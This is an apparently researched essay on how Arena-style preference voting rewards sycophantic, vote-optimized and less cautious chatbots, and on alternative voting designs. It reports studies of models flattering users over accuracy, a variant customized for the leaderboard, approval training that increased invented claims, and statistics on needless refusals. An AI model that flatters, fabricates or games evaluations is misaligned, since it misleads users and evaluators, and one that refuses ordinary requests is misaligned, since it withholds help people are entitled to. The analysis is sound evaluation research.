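Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It's one of the flaws most likely to raise a model's score, because users see the agreement immediately and any harm comes later. Several recent experiments tested whether people prefer it.

The largest body of evidence on conflicts between people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The 11 models tested endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than human advisers did. Even on Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

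In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot endorsed what half the participants had done and disapproved of what the others had done. People who received endorsement rated the responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return. They were also more convinced that they were right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points.

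Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged their side to be in the wrong, read one reply, and wrote to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. For about half of these participants, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. Warmth had no significant effect on how people rated the reply's quality, so the preference seems to come from the agreement itself.

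However, these participants saw only one kind of reply, whereas an Arena visitor sees two answers together and might notice that one is flattering. The comparison also had no neutral condition, so it can't show whether participants liked praise or disliked criticism.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a format closer to Arena's in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people describe a personal problem and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots in random order. One chatbot affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. All three ran on the same model, with the same instructions on tone and formatting. When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

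Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice objective, so at least some users recognize candour and want it.

The result suggests roughly how many Arena points sycophancy might add. The other two chatbots got an average of 22.7% each. If people chose between pairs in the same proportions, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the sycophantic one would win about 71% of battles against either, a lead of about 150 points. That lead applies only to personal advice. If one Arena prompt in twenty asks for such advice and voters have no preference on the rest, the lead shrinks to about 7 points, about twice the gain calculated earlier for a model that makes up answers on 5% of prompts.

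### How much flattery is enough

More flattery doesn't always win more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. One put accuracy above agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. The researchers tested how many factual questions each version still got right after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one of the versions and rated it out of five.

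| Version | Correct after pressure | What participants' ratings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Lowest on respect and satisfaction |
| Baseline | 59.6% | Highest average on satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26) |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from baseline |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from baseline |

The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 on satisfaction and 3.73 on trust, although it had been instructed to stay respectful. Without any pressure, all four scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test.

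The ordinary model already validated users in 78% of responses on a test of social situations, compared with 50% for the accuracy-first version and 94% for the sycophantic ones. Extra flattery may have gained nothing because the ordinary model was already so agreeable. If Arena's voters react the same way, a developer would gain little by making a typical chatbot more sycophantic, but may lose votes by making it less so.

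Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so the participants didn't knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder. In a second study, 198 people used one of the four versions to improve emails they had written. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions, so flattery may do little harm on a simple task.

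Some of the harm appears only after weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom had up to 12 conversations about personal matters with one chatbot. Those with the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social contacts than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. The difference is small, and a vote at the end of a conversation can't capture it, because the user doesn't yet know about it and may never connect it with the chatbot.

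Arena could in principle add agreement to the style control formula, as it did with tone. But users are often right, and correcting for the average effect of agreement would penalize models for agreeing with them even in those cases. Measuring sycophancy requires judging whether the agreement was justified, and in a quarrel between friends, for example, that is much harder than counting headings.

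### A model made for the vote

Developers who know what voters like can build it into their models. The best-known case is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. The version on Arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", differed from the one the public could download. Arena said that its version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site, and tightened its rules.

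The experimental version was among the models that dropped when Chen and colleagues corrected for style and tone that month, so voters had rewarded its manner to some extent. Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of that score would also have downloaded a different model from the one voters had rated.

### Who could practise on Arena

The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The group was led by researchers at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena. They examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. A developer could see how each variant scored and publish only the best result.

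They also found large differences in how much data companies received. Every battle gives a developer a real prompt and a reaction to its model's answer. By their estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. A model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, and one from the small company Reka in at most 3.3%. Old prompts are useful for training because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

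Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. It said it had tested nine variants for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. That dispute is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for models whose developers had released everything about them, and adding open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%.

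### Luck and selection

The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing can raise a score. The paper's simulation shows a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena pointed out that these gains depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

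A short calculation shows how such different answers can arise. Suppose a company submits identical copies of one model, and each copy's score has a margin of ±10 points. Chance alone will put some scores above the model's true strength. On average, the highest score among 27 copies will be about 10 points too high, and among 50 copies about 11, close to Arena's estimate. New votes correct this error by moving the top copy's score back toward the model's true strength.

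If the variants really differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will be nearly 40 points better than the average variant, and new votes will confirm the lead. Arena regards this as a good thing because private testing helps companies find their best models, but it does so only as far as voters can judge. Testing will select a variant just as reliably if it leads because it flatters more or invents convincing details.

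Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and two different versions of a larger one scored 1,059 and 1,097. The confidence intervals overlapped in both cases, so neither result is strong evidence. But four other models ranked between the identical copies, which shows how much chance can affect a model's rank.

### Arena's policy now

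Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, directly address what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score before its model is public must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public model. Arena also marks scores that began in private testing as preliminary until it has enough new votes from after the release, which should remove most of the luck from the score.

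Developers may still test several private variants, limited only by the site's capacity, and may withdraw them. Arena shares the results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena did adopt their proposal for a public list of retired models. The researchers had counted 205 models that Arena had practically stopped showing to visitors, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

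Arena still gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models, to help them improve. An earlier policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, capped this data at 20% of the votes, while the current policy states no percentage. The rules also require at least 20% of battles to be between two public models.

Letting every developer test 27 variants and giving them all the same data would make the competition between companies fairer. But developers could still select for what voters like, and traits that voters don't notice would still have no influence on which variant wins.

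### Training on approval

To test how Arena data affects a model, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a small model the same amount of training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples drawn from Arena battles. An AI judge then compared the copies' answers with Llama-3.1-8B's on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

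| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled, but its knowledge didn't improve. Arena objected that the test used fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much on Arena. The objection is fair, though rankings on this test had matched Arena's closely. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model picked up a style that the judge liked or became better at open-ended requests that multiple-choice questions don't cover. Practising on real requests is a reasonable way to improve a chatbot, and a higher score after such training can be partly deserved.

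El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked directly for false claims. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 people simulated by another language model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. A second training method also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

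The audience saw only the finished messages, not the source texts, so it couldn't spot invented details. In one example, neither the original description of a watch case nor the untrained model's message mentioned the material. The model trained with the second method advertised "soft and flexible silicone", although the instructions had told the models to stay truthful.

These are the results of the second method, with another AI model checking the messages against their sources:

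| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where nearly three times as many contained disinformation, though the rate stayed below 5%. A win rate of 57.5% corresponds to a lead of about 53 rating points. If readers had caught every additional false post and always voted against it, the lead would still have been about 40 points, so even perfect detection would have done little to discourage the training.

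The study's main weakness is that its simulated audience may not share people's tastes. In the one check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales texts in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated result. Since July 2026, Arena has offered rankings by models trained to imitate its voters, so developers don't need a live audience to find out what is likely to win.

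Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, an exception that the researchers don't explain. Training for approval can evidently make a model more truthful, but a developer who looked only at the win rates couldn't have told which of the two models had become more truthful.

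## Refusals and harmful requests

A refusal nearly always disappoints the voter, who asked for something and did not get it. But whether the model was right to refuse depends on what its help would have led to.

A model can make two kinds of mistake here. It can help with a harmful request, such as a letter meant to frighten a witness, or it can turn down a harmless one, such as a crime novelist's question about how detectives estimate a time of death. Each mistake has its own error rate:

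harmful compliance = harmful requests the model helps with / all harmful requests

over-refusal = harmless requests the model refuses / all harmless requests

It is easy to bring either rate to zero on its own. A model that refuses everything never helps anyone do harm, and a model that refuses nothing never turns away a novelist. (A model that declines because it doesn't know the answer is abstaining, which counts in neither rate.)

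How a model refuses also matters, because a refusal can still help the user. If a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, one model may decline in a single sentence. Another may also decline, but explain that this is often illegal and offer to help the user raise their suspicions with the partner.

### How opposite errors can earn the same votes

In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 prompts are harmful and another 20 sound alarming but are harmless, like "How do I kill a process on my computer?" Three models each face the same rival, which answers every prompt. Voters choose the rival whenever a model refuses, and otherwise split evenly.

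| Model | Harmful requests it helps with | Alarming but harmless requests it refuses | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 49% |
| Muddled | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 49% |
| Unrestricted | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% |

The careful model and the muddled model each refuse 20 prompts. About nine in ten of the careful model's refusals are right, compared with one in ten of the muddled model's, but they get the same share of votes because the votes reflect only the number of refusals. The unrestricted model, which helps with every harmful request, finishes about 7 points above both.

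### Who votes on a harmful request

On Arena, the person who writes a prompt also votes on the answers. If someone asks for a letter threatening a witness, the witness has no say in which answer wins. Some visitors who type such requests are only testing the models and may well vote for a refusal, but a visitor who wants the letter will not. Arena's video ranking used to include votes from other people, but according to Arena's changelog, only the prompt's author has been able to vote there since March 2026.

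Votes from bystanders might not solve the problem either. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) asked participants how ethically appropriate a chatbot's response was. The type of response, from full compliance to flat refusal, accounted for about 22% of the variation in their judgements, while the intent behind the request accounted for 0.04%. Even when asked about ethics, participants seem to have judged mostly by how the chatbot treated the user.

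Harmful requests are also rare. Chiang and colleagues ran early conversations through an automatic moderation tool from OpenAI, which flagged 3% of requests as unsafe. If a site blocks such a prompt before the models reply, there are no answers to vote on.

Arena's current leaderboard policy and its FAQ contain no rule about refusals or flagged prompts. The vote filters in the changelog deal with other problems, such as leaked model names and arbitrary voting. Under these published rules, a vote against a refusal counts as a loss, as it would for any other answer.

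### How refusals fared in Arena's votes

Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence, from 49,938 battles in which the visitor sent a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a small language model that classified the rest with 88% accuracy. The categories separate ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or decency, from technical refusals, which cite a lack of data or ability. A third category, disclaimers, covers responses that state a reservation but still attempt the task.

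| Response | Share of all responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Many of the ties probably come from battles in which both models refused. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%.

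Both answers in a battle respond to the same prompt, so difficult prompts can't explain the gap. Weaker models might refuse more often, but the gap remained after Pasch adjusted for the models and the length of their answers. After these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

Refusals have a modest effect on a model's score because they are uncommon. Ethical refusals scored 28.5%, counting a tie as half a win. By the approximation for closely matched models, a model that refused 2.7% of prompts and scored 28.5% on them would lose about 4 points. If it refused three times as often, it would lose about 12 points, enough to drop it several places near the top of the table.

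Pasch also ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of battles and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Among flagged prompts, refusals won most often (15% to 17%) when the prompt involved hate speech or illegal activity. They won least often (5%) when it involved sex or violence, which is below the 7% for unflagged prompts.

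So voters distinguish somewhat between justified and needless refusals. But if we apply these results to the invented example, using flagged prompts as a proxy for harmful ones, the careful model scores only about 0.8 points higher than the muddled one, which is well within Arena's margins of error.

### What softens a refusal

Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a 9-point higher win rate, perhaps because longer refusals give reasons or suggest alternatives. Refusals that stayed closer to the prompt's wording and subject did better by 1.6 points. These are correlations, and length is a crude measure of how much a refusal explains.

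When researchers asked users directly, the results were similar. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises earlier work in which users generally preferred refusals that included explanations and alternatives over bare denials. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explaining occasional refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants still rated refusals below made-up answers.

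A good explanation can win votes for a refusal that was wrong. If a model politely explains why it won't discuss a time of death with the novelist, it has still failed to help, but the voter may forgive it. How a model refuses should therefore be measured separately from the two error rates.

### AI judges are kinder to ethical refusals

In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) gave the same battles to two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge, 27% with Llama, and 8% with users.

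Those raw percentages exaggerate the difference, because the AI judges declared far fewer ties than people did. The next table counts each tie as half a win.

| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34% | 28.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |

The AI judges still rate ethical refusals 6 to 12 points higher than users do. Users penalize a refusal on principle more than an admission of inability, and both AI judges do the opposite.

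Pasch attributes this to the judges' training, since AI companies teach their models to value safe behaviour, and takes no position on who is right. Neither the visitors' votes nor the AI judges' ratings establish whether a given refusal was correct. A ranking that replaced visitors with AI judges would penalise refusals less, but it could be as lenient towards needless refusals as towards justified ones.

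### Evidence from other conversations

The models in Pasch's data date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may refuse less often or more gracefully. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closest to a replication on other data, but it measures whether users continue the conversation after a refusal instead of how they vote.

Kireyev's method relies on the randomness in chatbots' responses, which means the same model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. For example, two people sent the chatbot Vicuna-13b an identical request for a gangster's speech, "a little more violent". It refused one, who left, and answered the other, who wrote back. Kireyev compared many such cases, adjusting for each prompt's content and riskiness, to estimate how much the refusal itself caused people to leave.

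The data covered 15 models in two public collections of conversations. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and collection with enough data, a refusal made users significantly less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

For GPT-4, the loss shrank from 17.4 points in the March 2023 version to 13.4 in the November 2023 version and 9.8 in the January 2024 version. For the more recent GPT-4.1-mini, it was close to zero. Newer refusals may bother people less, but the loss also depends on the users. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic and only 2.9 in a sample selected for risky prompts.

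Users who keep writing after a refusal aren't necessarily satisfied with it. GPT-3.5-turbo's refusals seemed to make users slightly more likely to write again, though this could have been chance. Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty messages from these users repeated or escalated the refused request. Such users might continue a conversation at length and still vote against every refusal.

Simple comparisons can also greatly exaggerate the effect of refusals. For the model Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap fell to 3 points after the adjustment. Most of the original gap arose because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply. Pasch's results are less exposed to this problem because each voter saw two replies to the same prompt.

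Refusals can also affect competition between companies. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used Arena data to model which chatbots people choose when some refuse. It found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for users with risky prompts. A developer who wants those users, or their votes, has a reason to make its models refuse less.

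### What users' dislike of refusals is good for

Votes against refusals arguably deserve to be taken seriously. Pasch found that 70% of ethical refusals answered prompts that the moderation tool had not flagged, including lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. If most refusals are needless, a voter who dislikes refusals will usually be right. Visitors also make harmless requests that no test designer would have thought of, and their votes show which refusals get in the way of ordinary use.

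Users are good judges of unnecessary refusals because they are the ones affected. A novelist who can't get an answer about forensic medicine knows what the refusal prevented. When a chatbot complies with a harmful request, the harm falls on someone else, and the user may be responsible for it.

The 70% figure should be treated with some caution because an automatic tool detects only certain categories of content and can miss harmful requests outside them. Voters also mostly rejected refusals of prompts that the tool did flag. Lost battles are therefore useful for finding over-refusal, provided that somebody reads the prompts and removes the cases where the model was right to refuse. Simply training a model to win those battles would reduce over-refusal but also increase compliance with harmful requests.

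### Testing the two errors separately

Targeted benchmarks avoid the problem because their designers decide beforehand which requests a model should refuse. SORRY-Bench measures harmful compliance as the share of unsafe requests that a model fulfils. XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and adds 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Using both sets exposes models that refuse because of alarming words as well as models that answer everything.

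*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), which used SORRY-Bench, classified thousands of responses in two steps. Software first searched for phrases such as "can't help". It marked a refusal when GPT-4.1 answered a request about removing watermarks from copyrighted images with "Sorry, I can't help with that". An AI judge then classified longer responses that contained refusal phrases. It counted one response as a refusal because the model declined to write a tweet mocking people for their appearance, even though the model offered to write a positive one instead.

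The judge only has to decide whether the model did what the user asked, so a general bias toward ethical refusals should affect its decisions less than in Pasch's second study.

These tests need far fewer prompts than Arena does. If a model refuses 4% of 250 safe prompts, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. If 3% of prompts were flagged, as in Arena's early data, Arena would need more than 8,000 battles per model to collect 250 flagged prompts. Someone would still have to decide which of those prompts a model should refuse.

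XSTest's safe prompts all sound risky, so a model that refuses 4% of them will refuse a much smaller share of ordinary requests.

People also disagree about what counts as harmful. One prompt in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* asked for a tweet supporting the legalization of abortion, and the model wrote one. The label "comply" is clearly correct, but whether the model was wrong to comply depends on which policy one thinks it should follow.

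Longer tests measure how a model behaves as a conversation develops. In the *Alignment Leaderboard*, from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, an AI model plays a user whose requests may move gradually from innocent to harmful. An AI judge rates the tested model's conduct from 1 to 5, and 4 or 5 is a pass. In the leaderboard's guidance, Prolific warns against both over-refusal and under-refusal and describes the goal as "appropriate calibration, not maximum refusal".

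The choice of judge affects the pass rate. On about 450 transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average score of 4.06 and GPT-5.2 gave 3.43, while human raters gave an average of 3.67 on a sample. The judges largely agreed on which responses were better, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than their pass rates.

A combined score can also hide whether a model fails by helping too readily or by refusing too much, as Petrova and Burden's overall pass rates do.

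### From refusing to "safe completions"

Both error rates classify each response as either help or a refusal. In August 2025 OpenAI proposed a different standard in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues. Models had previously learned to judge the request and then either answer it fully or decline. The new training assesses the safety of the response instead, and the model should be as helpful as it can while staying safe.

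The change matters most for questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. Suppose somebody asks how fraudsters persuade elderly people to reveal their bank details. The person may be a fraudster, or may be worried about their mother. A model that has to classify the request as harmful or harmless will sometimes get it wrong. A safe completion is acceptable in either case, because it can describe the warning signs and explain how to block suspicious callers without supplying a script to use on a victim.

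To score such answers, a grader has to assess how much harm they could enable and how much of the legitimate need they meet. A two-way classification would count the reply that declined to mock people and offered a positive tweet as a refusal, the same as "Sorry, I can't help with that". Under the newer standard, that reply could be close to the ideal answer.

Safe completions may also reduce the conflict between safety and votes. In Pasch's data, ethical disclaimers won 27% of battles against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. Disclaimers are only a rough proxy for safe completions, because a disclaimer sometimes precedes the content that a safe completion would leave out. A model probably loses fewer votes by giving partial help than by refusing outright, but a visitor who wants the fraudster's script will still vote for the model that writes it.

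## Changes to who votes, on what, and how

Arena and several research groups have kept the comparison of two answers but changed the prompts, the voters, the ballot or the judge. Most of these changes make a trait appear more often or easier to see. The few that help voters detect errors take minutes per vote.

### Harder prompts

The easiest change is to count only some of the battles. Arena Expert, which opened in November 2025, ranks models only on the hardest prompts from expert users. A month later, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models' Arena Expert scores with their general scores.

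Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level in the general ranking, with 1,460 and 1,465 points. On expert prompts Opus had 1,545 and Grok 1,440, so Opus would win about 65 of every 100 battles on those prompts. Models that reason at length before answering scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than in the general ranking, while the others scored a median of 9 points lower. But Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without extended reasoning and only about 52 with it.

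A flaw is easier to detect in a category's rating when the affected prompts are concentrated there. Under the approximation for closely matched models, a flaw that loses every vote on 1% of all prompts lowers a model's overall rating by about 3.5 points. If all those prompts fall into a category with 5% of the traffic, the flaw affects 20% of the category and lowers the model's rating there by about 70 points. The category has only a twentieth of the votes, so its margins of error are about 4.5 times as wide, but the effect is 20 times as large.

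Selecting expert prompts also selects voters, because the person who writes a prompt also votes on the answers. A chemist who asks about a reaction may well notice a wrong reagent. But a student can paste in an exam question that looks just as advanced, and even the chemist may be asking because they don't know the answer. The scores can't show how much of Opus's lead came from making fewer errors and how much came from a manner that experts like.

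### A ranking for each prompt

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* takes the same idea much further by estimating a separate ranking for every prompt. Counting votes can't produce such rankings, because almost every prompt on Arena is new. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* page, which presents 128,287 of the comparisons, different pairs of models almost never answer the same prompt.

The method therefore trains a language model to read a prompt and output a strength for each competing model. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that the strengths now depend on the prompt x:

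P(A beats B on x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a(x) − b(x))))

If model A has usually beaten model B on questions about tenancy law, the trained model should give A a higher strength than B on a new question about a deposit, even though nobody has voted on that question. Averaging the strengths over a set of prompts gives a ranking for one firm or one type of work. On Arena's data, these rankings captured the differences between models better than the single averaged leaderboard.

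A firm that mainly reads contracts could thus get a ranking for contract questions alone, but that ranking would still predict votes. If the people who asked about contracts couldn't tell that a clause was missing from the answer, the ranking will favour the models whose incomplete answers pleased them. The predictions are also hard to check for an unusual prompt, because there are few votes on similar ones.

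Since February 2026, Arena has offered Max, which sends each user's prompt to the model it rates as most capable for that prompt. Max draws on more than five million votes, so any blind spot in them affects which model answers, as well as which model ranks first.

### Voters who know the subject

The evidence suggests that using expert voters does little to reduce missed errors unless the experts also check the answers. Arena and the company DataTecnica have supported BiomedArena, a separate track for biomedical questions.

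*VisionArena* (2024), a study of Arena's battles about images, had four doctoral students judge battles by their own preference. The students' votes ranked the models in nearly the same order as users' votes did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. On 100 battles, users agreed with the students 72% of the time when ties were left out, and the students agreed with each other 77% of the time.

*VisionArena* treats this as evidence that users' votes are reliable, and they are reliable as a measure of preference. It also means that replacing ordinary users with doctoral students hardly changed the result. The Berkeley graduate students who rejudged early text battles looked up the facts, and they saw a considerably larger gap between a strong model and a weak one than users did. The models and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but checking the facts probably mattered more than the judges'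 education.

### Voters who resemble the public

Arena's voters are self-selected, and their makeup can change how models rank. Suppose people under 35 choose model A over model B 60% of the time, and older people choose B 60% of the time. On a site where 80% of voters are under 35, A wins 56% of battles and leads by about 42 rating points. If the two age groups were equal in size, the models would tie.

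Prolific deals with this in its HUMAINE ranking by recruiting and paying voters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States, who compared 28 models. Prolific sampled 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, including Reform UK supporters and American independents, and paid participants £9 an hour. Preferences differed most by age, and a model's rank could change substantially from one age group to another.

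Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, launched in September 2025, takes votes from the company's own network of contributors and breaks its ranking down by characteristics such as age, education and language. Many of the contributors help produce training data for AI models, so they may be more practised at judging answers than most people but less typical of the public.

Balanced samples make it clearer whose preferences a ranking represents. That matters for the fourth condition, because groups may value caution or warmth differently. It doesn't help with the third, because voters in a perfectly representative sample still wouldn't look up the court case that a model cites. Paid participants may also ask questions whose answers they don't need, which gives them less reason to read closely.

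### Careless and dishonest votes

Another advantage of recruited voters is that the organiser knows who they are. On an open site, some people click at random and others may try to promote a particular model. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) simulated both behaviours in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, using a public set of about 55,000 Arena battles among 64 models.

Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved Llama-2-13b-chat up five places and Mistral-7b-instruct down five, and left Llama-2-7b-chat where it was. When 10% of the votes were cast to favour one of these models, that model always rose by at least four places.

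Random votes and deliberate votes damage a ranking in different ways. If a coin toss decides one battle in ten, a model that would have won 60% wins 59%, and its lead shrinks from about 70 points to 63. Other leads shrink similarly, so the order should stay mostly the same when there are enough votes. In the simulation, each model had only about 1,700 battles on average, compared with about 43,000 on Text Arena in November 2026, so chance could affect the order much more.

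Votes cast to manipulate the ranking push in the same direction, so a larger sample doesn't cancel them out. If manipulators decide 10% of an average model's battles in its favour, it wins 55% instead of 50% and gains about 35 points. They would need many more votes today to reach 10%, but newly released models are easier targets because they have few votes and the site shows them often.

Zhao and colleagues also showed that a program could vote on the live site. In October 2024 they used one to enter 100 prompts, and it got past both of the site's bot checks. They had it vote "tie" each time to avoid distorting the ranking. Arena has since added its filter for users whose votes look arbitrary. Such filters have to distinguish careless votes from honest disagreement, which is difficult on questions of taste.

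### Separate votes for separate traits

Voters could judge separately which answer is more accurate, more helpful and safer, instead of only which is better. This would help most with the fourth condition. A voter who prefers a confident guess to "I don't know" could still mark "I don't know" as more honest, which a single vote can't record.

HUMAINE asks participants about several qualities as well as their overall choice. Ties made up 10% of the overall verdicts, compared with 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Most of the ties on safety probably come from conversations in which neither model faced a safety problem, so participants had no evidence for judging which was safer, even when asked.

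Asking people to judge each quality of an answer separately doesn't guarantee agreement either. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students compare answers to questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" The students had no time limit and judged the thesis, organization, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style separately. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

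That study was small and used questions without right answers, so people might agree more about accuracy. But a vote on accuracy records how accurate an answer seems. Adding an accuracy question to the ballot won't help someone who can't tell whether 1931 is the right date for a bridge, and that person may choose the answer they liked better.

Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to give a written reason for their choice. This might make careless voters think or abstain, and a reason such as "the second answer invented a source" would show which trait decided the vote. They haven't tested the idea, and they warn that longer ballots could burden volunteers too much.

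### Ratings instead of choices

Absolute ratings, such as one to five stars, could reveal flaws that all models share, which head-to-head votes can't. If every model became less accurate and voters noticed, the average rating might fall from, say, 4.2 to 3.9.

The disadvantage of star ratings is that people use scales differently. One visitor gives four stars to anything useful, and another reserves them for exceptional answers. Expectations also rise over time, so an answer rated 4.2 in 2026 may be much better than one rated 4.2 in 2023. Arena's founders chose comparisons partly for this reason.

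Ratings are no protection against flattery either, as the low satisfaction scores for Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first chatbot showed.

### Voting after checking the facts

The rejudged Berkeley battles are the best evidence of what fact-checking adds. GPT-4-Turbo led Llama-2-13B by about 254 Arena points among ordinary voters, and by about 370 and 329 points with the two experts who checked the facts. These figures count every battle GPT-4-Turbo didn't win as a loss. Checking added roughly 75 to 115 points to the gap, although some of that may be due to the experts' knowledge.

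If voters spent four minutes checking the answers before each vote, about as long as the Berkeley experts needed, each vote would cost 60p at HUMAINE's rate of £9 an hour. The 1,000 votes that Arena normally requires before it lists a model would cost £600. Specialists would charge far more, but for general questions the price is not prohibitive. Volunteers would be harder to recruit, and those who agreed might be unusually careful and ask unusual questions.

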